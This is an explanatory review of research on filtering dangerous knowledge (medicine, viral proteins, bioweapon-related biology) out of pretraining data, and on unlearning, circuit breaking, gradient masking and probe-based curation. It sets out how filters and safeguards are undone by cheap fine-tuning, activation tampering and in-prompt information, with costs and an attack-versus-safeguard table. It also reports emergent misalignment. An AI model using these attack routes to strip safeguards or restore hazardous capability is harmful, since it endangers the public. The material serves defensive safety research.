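A model that knows no medicine should still decline a medical question, such as one about bone cysts, instead of inventing an answer. Reducing the amount of toxic text in training data can make toxic output harder to suppress, so filtering out knowledge might also make it harder to teach a model to refuse.

Rathi and Radford fine-tuned their 1.8-billion-parameter chat models to refuse health questions and answer everything else. They repeated the training three times and tested the models on new questions.

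| Pretraining data | Health questions | Other requests |
|---|---|---|
| Medical tokens removed | Refused about twice as often as by the unfiltered model | No notable increase in refusals |
| Medical tokens masked | Refused slightly less often than by the unfiltered model | Almost never refused |
| Medical documents removed | Refused | Refused almost as often as health questions |

The document-filtered model could not reliably tell which requests to refuse.

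Rathi and Radford think token removal helped because the model only has to tell familiar tokens from unfamiliar ones. If its pretraining data contained no medical terms, a health question looks different from anything in that data. Toxicity is harder to recognise because the same words appear in harmless sentences, so the model has to learn how people use them.

Probe results support this account. Probes trained on the filtered models' activations separated medical from non-medical text almost as well as probes trained on the unfiltered models' activations, and the gap was smaller for larger models. But the token-filtered models were much worse at separating neurology from infectious disease. A developer who removes several dangerous subjects this way may find it hard to teach the model a different response to each.

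The explanation may also account for the poor result with document filtering, though Rathi and Radford did not test this. The document-filtered model was still trained on medical terms scattered through the remaining documents, so health questions would be only partly unfamiliar to it. It did better when Rathi and Radford trained the models to produce a single refusal token instead of a sentence, which suggests that its difficulty depended partly on the form of the refusal.

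### A filter that cost $80 to undo

The UK AI Security Institute and its partners tested filtering on protein language models, which learn to fill in missing amino acids (the building blocks of proteins) in a sequence. Biologists use these models to design proteins, but someone might use one to design a more dangerous virus.

In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters. Their narrowest filter removed proteins from viruses that infect humans (0.11% of the data). The broadest removed all viral proteins and similar ones from other organisms (4.8%).

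The filters made the models worse at filling in amino acids in viral proteins, and made the larger models worse at predicting the effects of mutations in those proteins, but hardly changed performance on other proteins. As in Rathi and Radford's experiment, the effect grew with model size. Going from 8 million to 3 billion parameters improved predictions about viral mutations only 36% as much for models trained without viral proteins as for unfiltered ones. For non-viral mutations, the improvement was 99% as large.

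However, the damage was uneven, and retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, accounted for most of it. The largest filtered model predicted mutations in the influenza family almost as well as the unfiltered model, so a filter can work well on average but have little effect on a model's predictions for a dangerous virus.

The researchers then fine-tuned the filtered models on the missing viral proteins. The table shows the cost of restoring performance at filling in amino acids for the group of viruses where this took longest. The dollar figures assume $4 per hour for an Nvidia H100, a high-end AI chip. The figures for the two smaller models apply the study's price assumptions to its compute estimates.

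| Model size | Cost of restoring performance |
|---|---|
| 150 million parameters | $1 to $1.50 |
| 650 million parameters | $14 to $15 |
| 3 billion parameters | $47 to $79 |

On the same assumptions, restoring the largest model's ability to predict mutations cost only about $16 to $23. In the 650-million-parameter model, the pathogens on official biosecurity lists took only about $4 to $6 of computing, less than the slowest group. The repair slightly worsened performance on non-viral proteins, but by far less than it improved performance on viral ones.

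Some of the ability returned even without viral data. When the researchers fine-tuned the largest filtered model on measured effects of mutations in non-viral proteins, it closed 63% of its original gap in predicting viral mutations. It still did worse than an unfiltered model given the same fine-tuning.

Maiwald and colleagues trained each model only once, and for less than a third as many steps as the original models of this kind. The filters' effects were still growing when training ended, so longer training would probably have widened the gap and might have made it harder to close. Their tests also measure skill with viral proteins, which is only loosely related to the ability to cause harm.

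### Why the two results differ

The results conflict less than they seem to, because the studies measured different things. Rathi and Radford compared filtering with unlearning, while Maiwald and colleagues calculated what it costs to undo a filter and did not test unlearning. Filtering could be more durable than unlearning and still be cheap to undo.

Cost estimates for the text models support this reading. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that reversing O'Brien and colleagues' filter would cost about $50 in computing for a single run, even though that filter had withstood up to 10,000 fine-tuning steps. At the protein study's prices, training Rathi and Radford's largest model from scratch would cost roughly $1,300, assuming the usual 20 tokens of text per parameter, and undoing its filter costs only a fraction of that.

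If a model is cheap to train, no safeguard can make adding knowledge to it expensive. Rathi and Radford suggest that a developer could restore the missing subject for trusted users at reasonable cost, while an attacker would find this expensive. But an attacker could also afford to restore it in models as small as Rathi and Radford's.

#### Does size make filters harder to undo?

The studies' results on model size also seem to conflict. In Rathi and Radford's experiment, larger models needed a smaller share of their pretraining tokens to recover, while larger protein models needed a larger share.

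Part of the explanation may be that Rathi and Radford gave larger models more pretraining text, while Maiwald and colleagues gave every model about 315 billion tokens. If a model and its pretraining text both grow tenfold while the share needed for recovery halves, the attacker needs five times as many tokens, and each takes more compute to process. The compute needed for an attack can therefore rise with model size in both studies. Maiwald and colleagues say it could plausibly become a substantial obstacle for much larger models, but nobody has measured this at the size of today's leading models.

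#### How much is there to relearn?

The filters also removed different shares of the training data. Medicine appeared in most of Rathi and Radford's documents, whereas even the broadest protein filter removed less than 5% of the sequences. Viral proteins follow the same chemistry as other proteins, so a protein model trained on filtered data may have less left to learn about them.

Other work suggests that models trained on filtered data still learn some of the knowledge the filtering was meant to keep out. Scale AI, which supplies training data, and its research partners examined Evo 2, an open DNA model whose developers had excluded the genomes of viruses that infect humans, animals and plants from its training data. They reported that harmful knowledge may persist in the model's hidden layers and that common techniques can recover it. But the protein study found limits to this, as models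 generally predicted a virus family well only if they had trained on proteins from that family.

#### Who has the missing data?

In both experiments the attacker had plenty of the right data, because medical papers and viral protein sequences are easy to download. The $80 doesn't include finding or preparing data, or the skill to fine-tune a model. Practical instructions for making a weapon may be much harder to find than a protein sequence, and an attacker who already has them needs the model less.

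According to the AI Security Institute's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026), developers have sometimes cited filtering to justify releasing a model's weights. That justification is weak when the removed data is also public. Maiwald and colleagues suggest controlling access either to the models or to the data needed to train them on dangerous tasks. Their results give some hope for data controls, since restricting one virus family's sequences would mostly affect performance on that family, with little effect on other research. But controls would work best for sequences that are not yet public, because people can keep copies of public ones.

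## Do filtering and algorithmic suppression protect better together?

Filtering dangerous knowledge out of the training data and also suppressing it with an algorithm usually protects a model better than filtering alone. In the largest study, a method called circuit breaking stopped some attacks that filtering alone did not. In a smaller one, a filtered model needed about 20 times as much text to relearn a subject if an algorithm had also suppressed that subject throughout pretraining. But no combination in the largest study withstood attackers who both retrained the model and gave it the missing information.

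### The filter in *Deep Ignorance*

In the largest study, *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters. They trained each model on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens with more instructional and specialist material. They repeated a little of the filtered data so that every model trained on the same amount of text.

The filter's blocklist has 6,178 technical terms. In a test, the filter caught 98% of the documents the team wanted to remove, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were among them. That share is probably lower in a real corpus, where such documents are much rarer than in the test set.

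The classifier that rechecks the flagged documents was trained on expert-labelled examples. Nearly all of these were scientific papers, so the team had a language model rewrite many of them as lectures, exams and articles.

Measuring the result was difficult because a model can do well on WMDP-Bio, the standard test, without knowing much biology. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46%. The team therefore used two harder versions. One leaves out questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. The other hides the options and checks which answer the model assigns the highest probability.

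| Filter for the web text | Filter for the final 50 billion tokens | Multiple choice | Options hidden | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Blocklist | Blocklist | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Blocklist | Blocklist and classifier | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |
| Blocklist and classifier | Blocklist and classifier | 35.3% | 25.7% | 57.4% |

When the answer options are hidden, the filtered models do about as well as guessing. In the multiple-choice test, the best filter cuts the model's lead over guessing from 18 points to 9. Some of the remaining lead may come from test-taking tricks that still work on the harder version of the test.

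General ability hardly declined, even though the blocklist removed more than 8% of the documents. O'Brien and colleagues concluded that removing too little is a more common problem than removing too much.

### Circuit breaking as a rival

The team compared filtering with circuit breaking, which had been the safeguard most resistant to tampering in an earlier benchmark. Circuit breaking trains small sets of extra weights at several of the model's layers. The training keeps activations on harmless text as they were, but turns those on dangerous text until they are at right angles to the originals. For example, an activation of (3, 4) could become (−4, 3), because 3 × (−4) + 4 × 3 = 0. The later layers then lose the information they normally use to answer. RMU instead pushes all activations on dangerous text towards one random point.

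The two safeguards worked about equally well on ordinary questions. Circuit breaking did slightly better on multiple choice, and filtering did slightly better when the options were hidden.

The difference appeared when the researchers fine-tuned the models on papers related to biological risk, for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. Circuit breaking failed early in this training. The filtered models learned some of the missing biology but still scored noticeably lower at the end than the original unfiltered model.

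Even fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles undid circuit breaking, while the filtered models' scores did not change. A company that adapts a downloaded model to its own documents could therefore remove circuit breaking by accident.

O'Brien and colleagues do not consider 10,000 steps a high barrier, since anyone equipped to run 100 steps can probably run thousands. They expect good data to be harder to obtain, possibly requiring tens of thousands of dollars and a lot of expert time. Maiwald and colleagues' $50 estimate for undoing the filter covers only the computing.

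### What circuit breaking adds to a filter

To measure how well a filtered model can use information in the prompt, the researchers had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write a question about each of 1,000 abstracts of biology papers. A non-expert would find the questions hard without the abstract and trivial with it. The filtered models did little better than guessing without the abstracts, but almost as well as the unfiltered model when given them.

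Circuit breaking helps here because it disrupts the model's processing of the subject, wherever the information comes from. Models with circuit breaking did poorly even when the abstract contained the answer.

The team tested all four versions that a comparison needs: no safeguard, each one alone, and both.

| Attack | Filtering | Circuit breaking | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example questions and answers in the prompt | Some protection | Better than filtering | Best |
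| Tampering with the activations | Better with options hidden | Better on multiple choice | Best |
| Fine-tuning on relevant papers | Holds up well | Fails early | Holds up well, perhaps slightly better |
| Supplying the information in the prompt | Fails | Holds | Holds |
| Fine-tuning and supplying the information | Fails | Fails | Fails |

O'Brien and colleagues call the two safeguards complementary because each covers a weakness of the other. The combination is clearly better than either safeguard alone only against the first two attacks. Circuit breaking adds little to the filter against fine-tuning, and the filter probably adds little to circuit breaking when the prompt supplies the information. A developer still benefits from using both because it cannot know which attack to expect.

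The failure in the last row is unsurprising because fine-tuning removes circuit breaking, and the filter never prevented the model from using information in its prompt. Layered protections work best when an attacker can't remove them one at a time, but someone who has the weights can.

O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can already find the information may gain little from a model that reads it to them. They also say that a company that runs its own model might benefit from filtering the training data, because it could then connect the model to a database of the removed material only for users it trusts.

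#### Teaching the model false facts

Some of what the team added to the filter didn't help. They suspected that a model would be harder to retrain if it had learned wrong answers, so they had Claude rewrite the dangerous papers with false information. One version was subtle enough to fool a non-expert, and the other repeatedly brought in basic cell biology.

Training on these documents made the models slightly slower to learn the real facts, but it often raised their test scores before any attack. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the false papers made the models more familiar with biology in general, which helped them guess. They also think that rewriting each paper separately failed to teach a coherent set of false beliefs.

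### Which harms does filtering suit?

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering is suited to removing precise knowledge but not to preventing harmful tendencies. They tested filtered models from Maini and colleagues' *Safety Pretraining* project and found that a series of examples in the prompt could still get the models to comply with harmful requests.

On this view, developers should filter out dangerous knowledge and then suppress whatever remains. For a harmful tendency, they may do better to leave some examples in the data, as Li and colleagues did with 4chan posts.

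The rule has exceptions, though. In *Alignment Pretraining*, removing most text about AI made a model less likely to choose misaligned actions, even though misalignment is a tendency. O'Brien and colleagues' models also had no chat training, so their study can't show whether filtering out dangerous biology makes a model better or worse at refusing questions about it.

### Training against the deleted documents

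Developers normally throw away the documents a filter removes. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) instead used some of them to train the model *not* to predict text on the unwanted subject. Like Rathi and Radford, they targeted medicine, and they pretrained models with 113 million to 1.03 billion parameters.

Their filter removed documents, starting with the most medical, until 20% of the corpus was gone. It caught 99% of medical documents in a test, but more than half of what it removed was not medical. For the suppression, they used only the most clearly medical quarter of the removed text, in which about 94% of documents were medical, because training against harmless documents could damage useful knowledge.

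After every 50 ordinary training steps, the method takes one step in the opposite direction. Leaving out the optimiser's refinements, the two kinds of step are

ordinary: θ ← θ − η ∇L(kept text)

suppression: θ ← θ + *c* η ∇L(removed medical text).

Here θ is the model's weights, L is its prediction error, and ∇L is the direction in which the error rises fastest. η is the step size, and *c* sets the strength of suppression. The ordinary steps make the model better at predicting the filtered corpus, and the suppression steps make it worse at predicting medical text. With these settings, the largest model took about 63,000 ordinary steps and 1,260 suppression steps.

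Glarou and Jaggi then fine-tuned each model on papers from PubMed, a medical archive, until it predicted such papers as well as the unfiltered model did. These are the results for the largest model size. The last two columns show the change in prediction error relative to the unfiltered model, so lower is better.

| Safeguard | PubMed tokens needed | Error on general text | Error on biology questions |
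|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.10 million | −0.02 | +0.44 |
| Token filtering | 0.23 million | +0.06 | +1.01 |
| Document filtering, then RMU | 0.15 million | +0.06 | +1.13 |
| Document filtering with suppression | 2.09 million | +0.01 | +0.59 |

Suppression multiplied the text needed by about 20, compared with 1.5 for RMU. The advantage grew with model size, from 3 times in the smallest model to 4, 14 and 20 times in the larger ones.

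Timing seems to matter more than the algorithm. When Glarou and Jaggi applied the same kind of suppression to the 521-million-parameter model after pretraining, using the same medical documents, the model needed only about 6% more text than with filtering alone. Suppression during pretraining raised the amount more than thirteenfold.

#### What suppression costs

The suppression steps add about 2% to the computing needed for pretraining. They also increase memory use by a third to a half, because the optimiser keeps running averages of past updates and the method needs a separate set for suppression.

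Sharing one set of averages would save that memory, but it badly damages related knowledge. In a 113-million-parameter model, suppression raised the error on biology abstracts by 0.57 with separate averages and by 25.6 with shared ones. Sharing also didn't make the model harder to retrain.

Even with separate averages, performance on biology drops somewhat. An error of +0.59 means that the largest model typically gives each token of a correct biology answer a probability 1.8 times lower than the unfiltered model does. With filtering alone, the probability is 1.6 times lower, so most of the drop comes from the filter.

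#### The missing cell

To find out how much filtering and suppression help each other, a researcher would also need to test suppression on the *unfiltered* corpus. The results at 1 billion parameters don't include that test.

| PubMed tokens needed | No suppression | Suppression |
|---|---|---|
| **Original corpus** | 0 | not measured |
| **Filtered corpus** | 0.10 million | 2.09 million |

The first figure is zero by definition, since the unfiltered model sets the target. If suppression alone required 1.99 million tokens, the combined effect of the two methods would equal the sum of their separate effects. If it required fewer, the combined effect would exceed that sum. The product rule is no use here because the starting value is zero.

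Glarou and Jaggi tested suppression without filtering at 113 million parameters, with a single fine-tuning run for each setting. Suppression alone made the model harder to retrain, but adding the filter protected much better for the same loss of general ability. They expect the filter to matter more in larger models, which might have enough capacity to learn medicine from the ordinary training steps despite the suppression. They applied RMU only to filtered models, so the comparison for RMU is incomplete at every size.

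#### Why the filter seems so much weaker here

Fine-tuning on 0.1 million tokens undid Glarou and Jaggi's filtering, while O'Brien and colleagues' filtering withstood 300 million. Differences in model size and subject probably explain some of this, but the first study also measured text prediction, while the second measured question answering. A model can learn to predict medical papers by picking up their style and vocabulary, without learning enough medicine to answer questions.

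Glarou and Jaggi's results suggest this happened. In the 521-million-parameter model, filtering raised the error on medical questions by 1.37. When the model again predicted PubMed papers as well as the unfiltered one, its error on the questions was still 1.54 above normal. Under the first test, a filter therefore counts as undone long before the knowledge has returned.

Suppression also looks less impressive when judged by question answering. Glarou and Jaggi continued fine-tuning the two largest models well past the point where their PubMed predictions had recovered. The suppressed models still did worse on medical questions than models with document filtering alone, but no worse than those with token filtering. Combining suppression with token filtering might work better than either, but Glarou and Jaggi have not tried it.

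The absolute numbers are small on any of these measures. Restoring PubMed predictions in the most resistant model took 0.01% as much text as its pretraining, an amount one high-end AI chip can process in roughly a minute.

### Confining knowledge to weights that can be deleted

Filtering and suppression both depend on finding the dangerous documents, and a classifier always misses some. *Gradient routing* reduces the damage from these mistakes. The developer trains the model on all the data but directs what it learns from dangerous text into a small set of weights, then deletes those weights. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) introduced an improved version called selective gradient masking.

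The developer first sets aside a few attention heads and other units in each layer as removable. Training then treats each document according to its label:

- **Dangerous.** The model calculates its updates as usual, but only the removable weights change.
- **Safe.** The removable weights are switched off, so the rest of the model learns to work without them.
- **Unlabelled.** Training proceeds as normal, and any weight can change.

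At the end of training, the developer sets the removable weights to zero. The original version of gradient routing blocks the learning signal as it travels back through the network, which also distorts the updates to other weights. Selective gradient masking calculates all the updates first and then discards the unwanted ones.

#### What happens to the documents a classifier misses

Shilov and colleagues tested the method on a 64-million-parameter model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish. They wanted to remove the model's knowledge of Spanish. They left some of the Spanish text unlabelled to simulate a classifier missing it.

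When they left 20% of it unlabelled, the model trained on 144 million tokens of Spanish without any masking. After they deleted the removable weights, it knew only as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000 tokens. The researchers call this ratio leakage:

leakage = 965,000 / 144,000,000 = 0.7%.

A filter has a leakage of 100% by definition, because the model learns normally from every document that the filter misses.

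The method works on unlabelled text because the removable weights have already learned to handle Spanish from the labelled examples. More Spanish text, labelled or not, mostly updates those same weights. Shilov and colleagues confirmed this by measuring how much each kind of text changed each set of weights with the masking turned off. Leakage fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

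If the labels are perfect, selective gradient masking has no advantage over a filter, and it makes the model slightly worse at English. It gains an advantage as soon as the classifier starts to miss documents.

#### Removing biology from Wikipedia

In a second experiment, Shilov and colleagues used real labels from Wikipedia's own topic classifier. They trained models with 254 million parameters on Wikipedia and tried to remove their knowledge of biology. They compared selective gradient masking with a narrow filter, which removed only biology articles, and a broad filter, which also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and environmental science.

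The masked model had less knowledge of biology than either filtered model, but kept more knowledge of neighbouring subjects than the broadly filtered one. The table shows how much fine-tuning text was needed to restore each model's predictions of biology articles.

| Safeguard | Tokens of biology needed |
|---|---|
| RMU | 13 million |
| Narrow filter | 85 million |
| Broad filter | 92 million |
| Selective gradient masking | 92 million |

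Masking was therefore about as hard to undo as the broad filter, but it slowed general learning by 5% to 6%. Shilov and colleagues did not test whether the models could answer questions, because models this small have learned too little. The researchers expect masking, like filtering, to be vulnerable to information in the prompt.

Selective gradient masking replaces the filter instead of adding to it, since both use the same labels. A developer could perhaps delete the most obviously dangerous documents and apply masking to the doubtful ones, but the main experiments used one method or the other. Masking also produces two models from one training run, a complete one for trusted users and a reduced one for everyone else.

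### Distilling a model after unlearning

Another approach starts with a model already trained on unfiltered data. In distillation, a "student" model learns to reproduce the outputs of a "teacher". Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) found in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* that distilling a model after unlearning can make the unlearning much harder to undo.

The researchers began with an idealised test. They trained one model on English and Korean and another on English alone, which is equivalent to perfect filtering. They then trained the bilingual model to match the English-only model's outputs until the two behaved almost identically. When they fine-tuned both on Korean, the bilingual model learned it much faster than the English-only model. A third model, trained from random weights to match the same outputs, learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model.

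Two models can therefore behave the same even though one still has the knowledge in its weights, and a new student model trained to imitate that one copies only its behaviour.

Training a student from scratch is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the unlearned model and then repairing it by distillation. Their method, UNDO, changes each weight to

θ′ = (1 − α) θ + α β N,

where N is random noise, β sets the size of the noise, and α sets how much of the original weight to replace. If a weight is 0.8, the noise is 0.5, α is 0.6 and β is 0.1, the new weight is 0.32 + 0.03 = 0.35. A higher α destroys more of the hidden knowledge but makes the repair take longer.

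At its strongest setting, UNDO made a model as hard to retrain as one pretrained on perfectly filtered data, using 60% to 80% of the computing needed to pretrain the filtered model. It also needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data. But UNDO saves computing only for a developer who already has an unfiltered model. A developer starting from nothing would have to pretrain that model first, so filtering would take less computing.

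The results were weaker on a more realistic task. When Lee and colleagues applied UNDO to a Gemma model with 2 billion parameters, dangerous knowledge of biology and cybersecurity became harder to restore, but the score on the general knowledge test MMLU fell by 4.88% on average. Other methods had a similar trade-off. The researchers suspect they did too little distillation to repair the model, since they used only 0.015% as much text as in its original pretraining.

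UNDO is better seen as a substitute for filtering than as a complement to it, since it aims for the same result by a different method. It is most attractive to companies that already distil large models into smaller, cheaper ones. They could make the large model unlearn the dangerous knowledge first at little extra cost, provided the smaller model has not already learned it elsewhere.

### What developers combine in practice

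Large developers generally use several safeguards at once. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, a review from August 2026, groups current safeguards into five kinds. Pretraining data filtering and post-training techniques change the model. Monitoring and access control limit what people can do with it. Evaluations before release help developers decide whether to release the model and which safeguards it needs.

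The second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls this strategy defence-in-depth, meaning that one safeguard should limit the harm when another fails. *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, groups data filtering, unlearning and distillation together because all three limit what a model can do. It puts access control and automated misuse detection in separate groups.

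Filters are the hardest of these safeguards to change. *Position* (2026), which warns that safety methods can also be used for censorship, rates the computing power and expertise that filters need as high or very high. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* adds that experiments with pretraining data are error-prone and slow to give results.

A company that runs its own model may prefer to screen inputs and outputs with a classifier, which it can update when someone finds a new attack. Filtering the training data broadly enough to make the model useless to someone building a weapon could also remove chemistry and biology that legitimate users need. O'Brien and colleagues reply that screening will never stop every attack, so it still helps if the model lacks the dangerous knowledge.

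Outsiders can rarely tell how much each safeguard contributes. When O'Brien and colleagues published their study in 2025, several developers had said they filtered training data for safety, including OpenAI for its open gpt-oss models. None had described the method, the amount of data removed or the effect on the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still finds that developers vary widely in how much they disclose about their safeguards, and that there is little evidence on how well safeguards work across real uses.

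## Can a model's internal representations show which data causes harmful behaviour?

A model's internal representations can show which data causes harmful behaviour when the behaviour comes from a distinct set of bad examples. In one test, removing the examples that a probe scored highest cut misaligned answers from 18.72% to 2.65%. But a language model that just read the examples was better at choosing which to remove, and neither method removed most of a chatbot's general habits. Representations are therefore mainly useful for deciding what to filter with less compute. They also make it possible to train on bad data while limiting what the model learns from it.

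### Scoring examples with a probe

To use a probe for curation, a developer trains it to separate activations on answers that show a behaviour from activations on answers that don't. The developer then runs it on every training example and removes those that score highest. Rathi and Radford's sparse-autoencoder labels for medical tokens also came from a model's activations, but they identified a subject, not a behaviour.

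Rosser and Lee (2026) used probes in *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, a project supervised by Josh Engels and Neel Nanda. For each behaviour, they had a model from the open OLMo 3 family write answers that showed it strongly and answers that showed the opposite, and trained a probe on the activations. The score of a training document *x* is

*s*(*x*) = ŵ · (*h*(*x*) − μ),

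where *h*(*x*) is the document's average activation, μ is the average over all the training documents, and ŵ is the probe's direction, scaled to length 1. Suppose that ŵ is (0.6, 0.8) and μ is (1, 1). A document at (4, 3) scores 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 2 = 3.4, and one at (0, 1) scores −0.6. The filter would remove the first document before the second.

### Persona vectors

Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and three colleagues introduced a similar tool in 2025. A persona vector is a direction in a model's activations that corresponds to a character trait, such as evil, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) or hallucination (making things up). Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting the Gradient*, describe how to extract one:

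1. Write instructions that bring out the trait and instructions that suppress it.
2. Have a language model answer questions under both kinds of instruction, and have a judge model discard answers that don't fit.
3. Run the model under study on the remaining answers and subtract its average activations without the trait from the average with it, as in ordinary steering. The result is the persona vector *v*.

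A persona vector can also help predict what a dataset will do to a model before any training takes place. For each example, the developer compares the training answer with the answer that the model would have given anyway:

projection difference = *v* · [*a*(question, training answer) − *a*(question, model's own answer)],

where *a* is the average activation. The model's own answer matters because training on text that the model would have written itself changes little. If the training answers lie much further along the "evil" direction than the model's own, the dataset will probably make the model more evil.

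In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) tested this score and a vector filter, which needs less compute and leaves out the model's own answer. They fine-tuned models on four datasets in which half the examples were bad, such as wrong medical advice or insecure code. They then removed the highest-scoring examples and trained again. Both scores worked well when the bad examples resembled the questions used to test the model. On a dataset of school mathematics mistakes, which don't resemble evil behaviour, the vector filter sometimes failed to find the bad examples at all.

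The same team also filtered a real dataset of conversations with an assistant. Training on all of it raised a model's instruction-following score from 38 to 67, but also raised its "evil" score from about 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100. Training on only the 5% that the vector filter rated safest gave the same instruction-following score, with an evil score of 0.8. The lower evil score may come partly from training on less data, since it generally rose with the amount of data.

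#### Where the directions fail

A direction in a model's activations can steer its behaviour well but still be poor at finding bad data. Epifano (2026), in *Correct, Don't Delete*, extracted a "reckless advisor" direction from a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. Adding it to the activations made the model's advice more reckless, and subtracting it from a model trained on bad medical advice made that model's advice less reckless. But the direction scored only 0.615 at separating bad medical advice from harmless chat, where guessing scores 0.5. It mostly tracked how confident and concrete the instructions were, and good advice can also be confident and concrete.

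Some traits may have no usable direction. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) reports that extraction can fail because the model refuses to write examples of the trait.

A developer also has to choose in advance which traits to screen for. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) used eight persona vectors to compare two kinds of training text that taught a model false facts. Only the sycophancy vector consistently separated the two kinds, and the "evil" vector sometimes gave the opposite of the expected result. According to the paper, this kind of screening cannot flag a failure that nobody anticipated.

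### Influence functions

Probes and persona vectors measure whether an example *resembles* a behaviour. Influence functions, which come from statistics, estimate whether it *causes* the behaviour. They approximate how the finished model would change if one example counted slightly more in training:

1. Express the behaviour as a number φ, such as the log-probability of a set of harmful answers.
2. Calculate the gradient of φ, which is the direction in which the model's weights would have to move to raise φ fastest.
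3. For each training example *z*, calculate the gradient of the prediction error L. Training on *z* pushes the weights the opposite way.
4. Correct that push for the rest of the training data, which resists some changes to the weights more than others.
5. Check how far the corrected push points in the direction that raises φ.

As a formula,

influence of *z* = −∇φᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(*z*),

where the matrix H describes the resistance in step 4. Leaving H out, suppose that a model has two weights and ∇φ is (2, 1). An example that pushes the weights by (1, 0) has an influence of 2, so it promotes the behaviour. One that pushes them by (−1, 1) has an influence of −1 and counteracts it.

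For a model with a billion weights, H would have a billion billion entries. Researchers therefore use approximations, most often EK-FAC, which treats the model's layers as independent.

Kowal and colleagues combined the two ideas by setting φ to the activation along a persona vector, a method they call "concept influence". In their tests on the four half-bad datasets, it filtered data better than ordinary influence functions and used about as much compute.

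### When the bad examples are known

The clearest comparison of these methods uses *emergent misalignment*, in which a model fine-tuned on bad examples from a narrow field starts giving harmful answers on unrelated subjects. Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 harmless conversations. For each method, they scored every example, removed the 6,000 with the highest scores and fine-tuned a model on the rest.

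The activation method in the table is adapted from work by the interpretability company Goodfire. It looks for documents on which fine-tuning shifted the model's activations in the same direction as it did on questions that bring out the behaviour. The judge was a Gemini model that read each example and scored it against a written description.

| How the 6,000 examples were chosen | Share of the bad examples removed | Misaligned answers |
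|---|---|---|
| No removal | – | 18.72% |
| At random | 50.3% | 13.94% |
| Influence functions (EK-FAC) | 70.8% | 12.15% |
| Activation method | 67.6% | 6.14% |
| Probe | 76.4% | 2.65% |
| Language-model judge | 97.3% | 0% |
| True labels | 100% | 0% |

The judge's task was easy because risky financial advice looks different from ordinary chat. But the activation method left half as much misalignment as influence functions did, even though it removed slightly fewer bad examples. Some bad examples therefore probably contribute more to misalignment than others.

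Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, tested this by fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model on bad career advice alone. About 45% of the model's answers were misaligned. Removing a random fifth of the examples barely changed that share. Removing the fifth with the most influence lowered it to about 40%, and removing the fifth with the least influence raised it to almost 55%. Removing the fifth that a safety classifier rated most harmful made no significant difference.

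These figures are averages over 12 training runs, so they are fairly reliable. They also show that an accurate ranking achieves little when all the data is bad, since training on only the least influential examples could still make a model misaligned.

Influence scores are less reliable when the target is noisy. Epifano tried to predict how removing groups of 685 examples would change a model that had learned from bad medical advice. The best method's predictions correlated at 0.87 with the real changes for the ten groups used to develop it, but at −0.05 for twenty new groups. The test was hard because random groups contain similar amounts of bad advice, and even predictions based on the true labels correlated at only 0.04. But on an easier test, the influence method also did worse than a judge that read the text. Of the 685 examples that the influence method ranked highest, 159 were harmless,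 compared with one of the judge's top 685.

### Filtering the broad habits of OLMo 3

Real fine-tuning data rarely divides neatly into good and bad examples, so Rosser and Lee turned to the data that teaches OLMo 3 to reason and answer questions. They started from a 7-billion-parameter version that had finished pretraining and "mid-training", a later stage with more mathematics, code and instructions. They fine-tuned it on about 25,000 documents, 1% of the full dataset.

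They looked for seven behaviours that were more common after fine-tuning:

- using bold type and similar formatting
- presenting both sides of an issue
- citing ethical frameworks
- leaning towards liberal views
- leaning towards the Chinese government's views
- telling users that their feelings are valid
- refusing harmful requests and redirecting the user.

For each behaviour and method, they removed the 10% of documents with the highest scores, fine-tuned a new model, and asked it 100 questions. They repeated this with 25% removed, and compared the results with those from removing the same number of documents at random.

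No method reliably beat removing documents at random, except on refusal. Only about 0.2% of the documents contained a phrase like "your feelings are valid", yet removing the top-ranked 10% of documents did not make the model use such phrases less often. The probe seemed to succeed once, on ethical frameworks, but the model in that case had barely learned to act as an assistant and scored low on every behaviour.

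Rosser and Lee also trained models on only the coding problems or only the reasoning problems. Most of the behaviours still appeared, some more weakly, even though a coding problem gives a model little reason to discuss both sides of a political question. Refusal did not increase, but it returned when they added to the coding data the documents that the probe or the judge had linked most strongly to refusal. This is good evidence that the model learned to refuse from a limited set of documents.

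#### Taught or elicited?

Rosser and Lee suggest two explanations. The model may learn these habits from faint signals that no filter can isolate because they are spread over almost every document. Or it may already have learned them as part of an "assistant" character, which any fine-tuning on assistant-like answers brings out.

They favour the second explanation for most of the behaviours. OLMo 3's mid-training included a lot of assistant-like text. Starting the mid-trained model's reasoning with "Okay," was enough to move its behaviour towards that of the fine-tuned model. For some habits the difference disappeared, but refusal did not increase. When they began from a version without mid-training, filtering worked somewhat better, as this explanation predicts.

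Work on persona vectors also supports it. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) extracted a usable direction for some traits after 0.22% of OLMo 3's pretraining. Directions from early in pretraining still steered the finished chat model, so later training had not created these traits from nothing. But the study covered four other traits, including evil and sycophancy, and a model can represent a trait without showing it in its behaviour.

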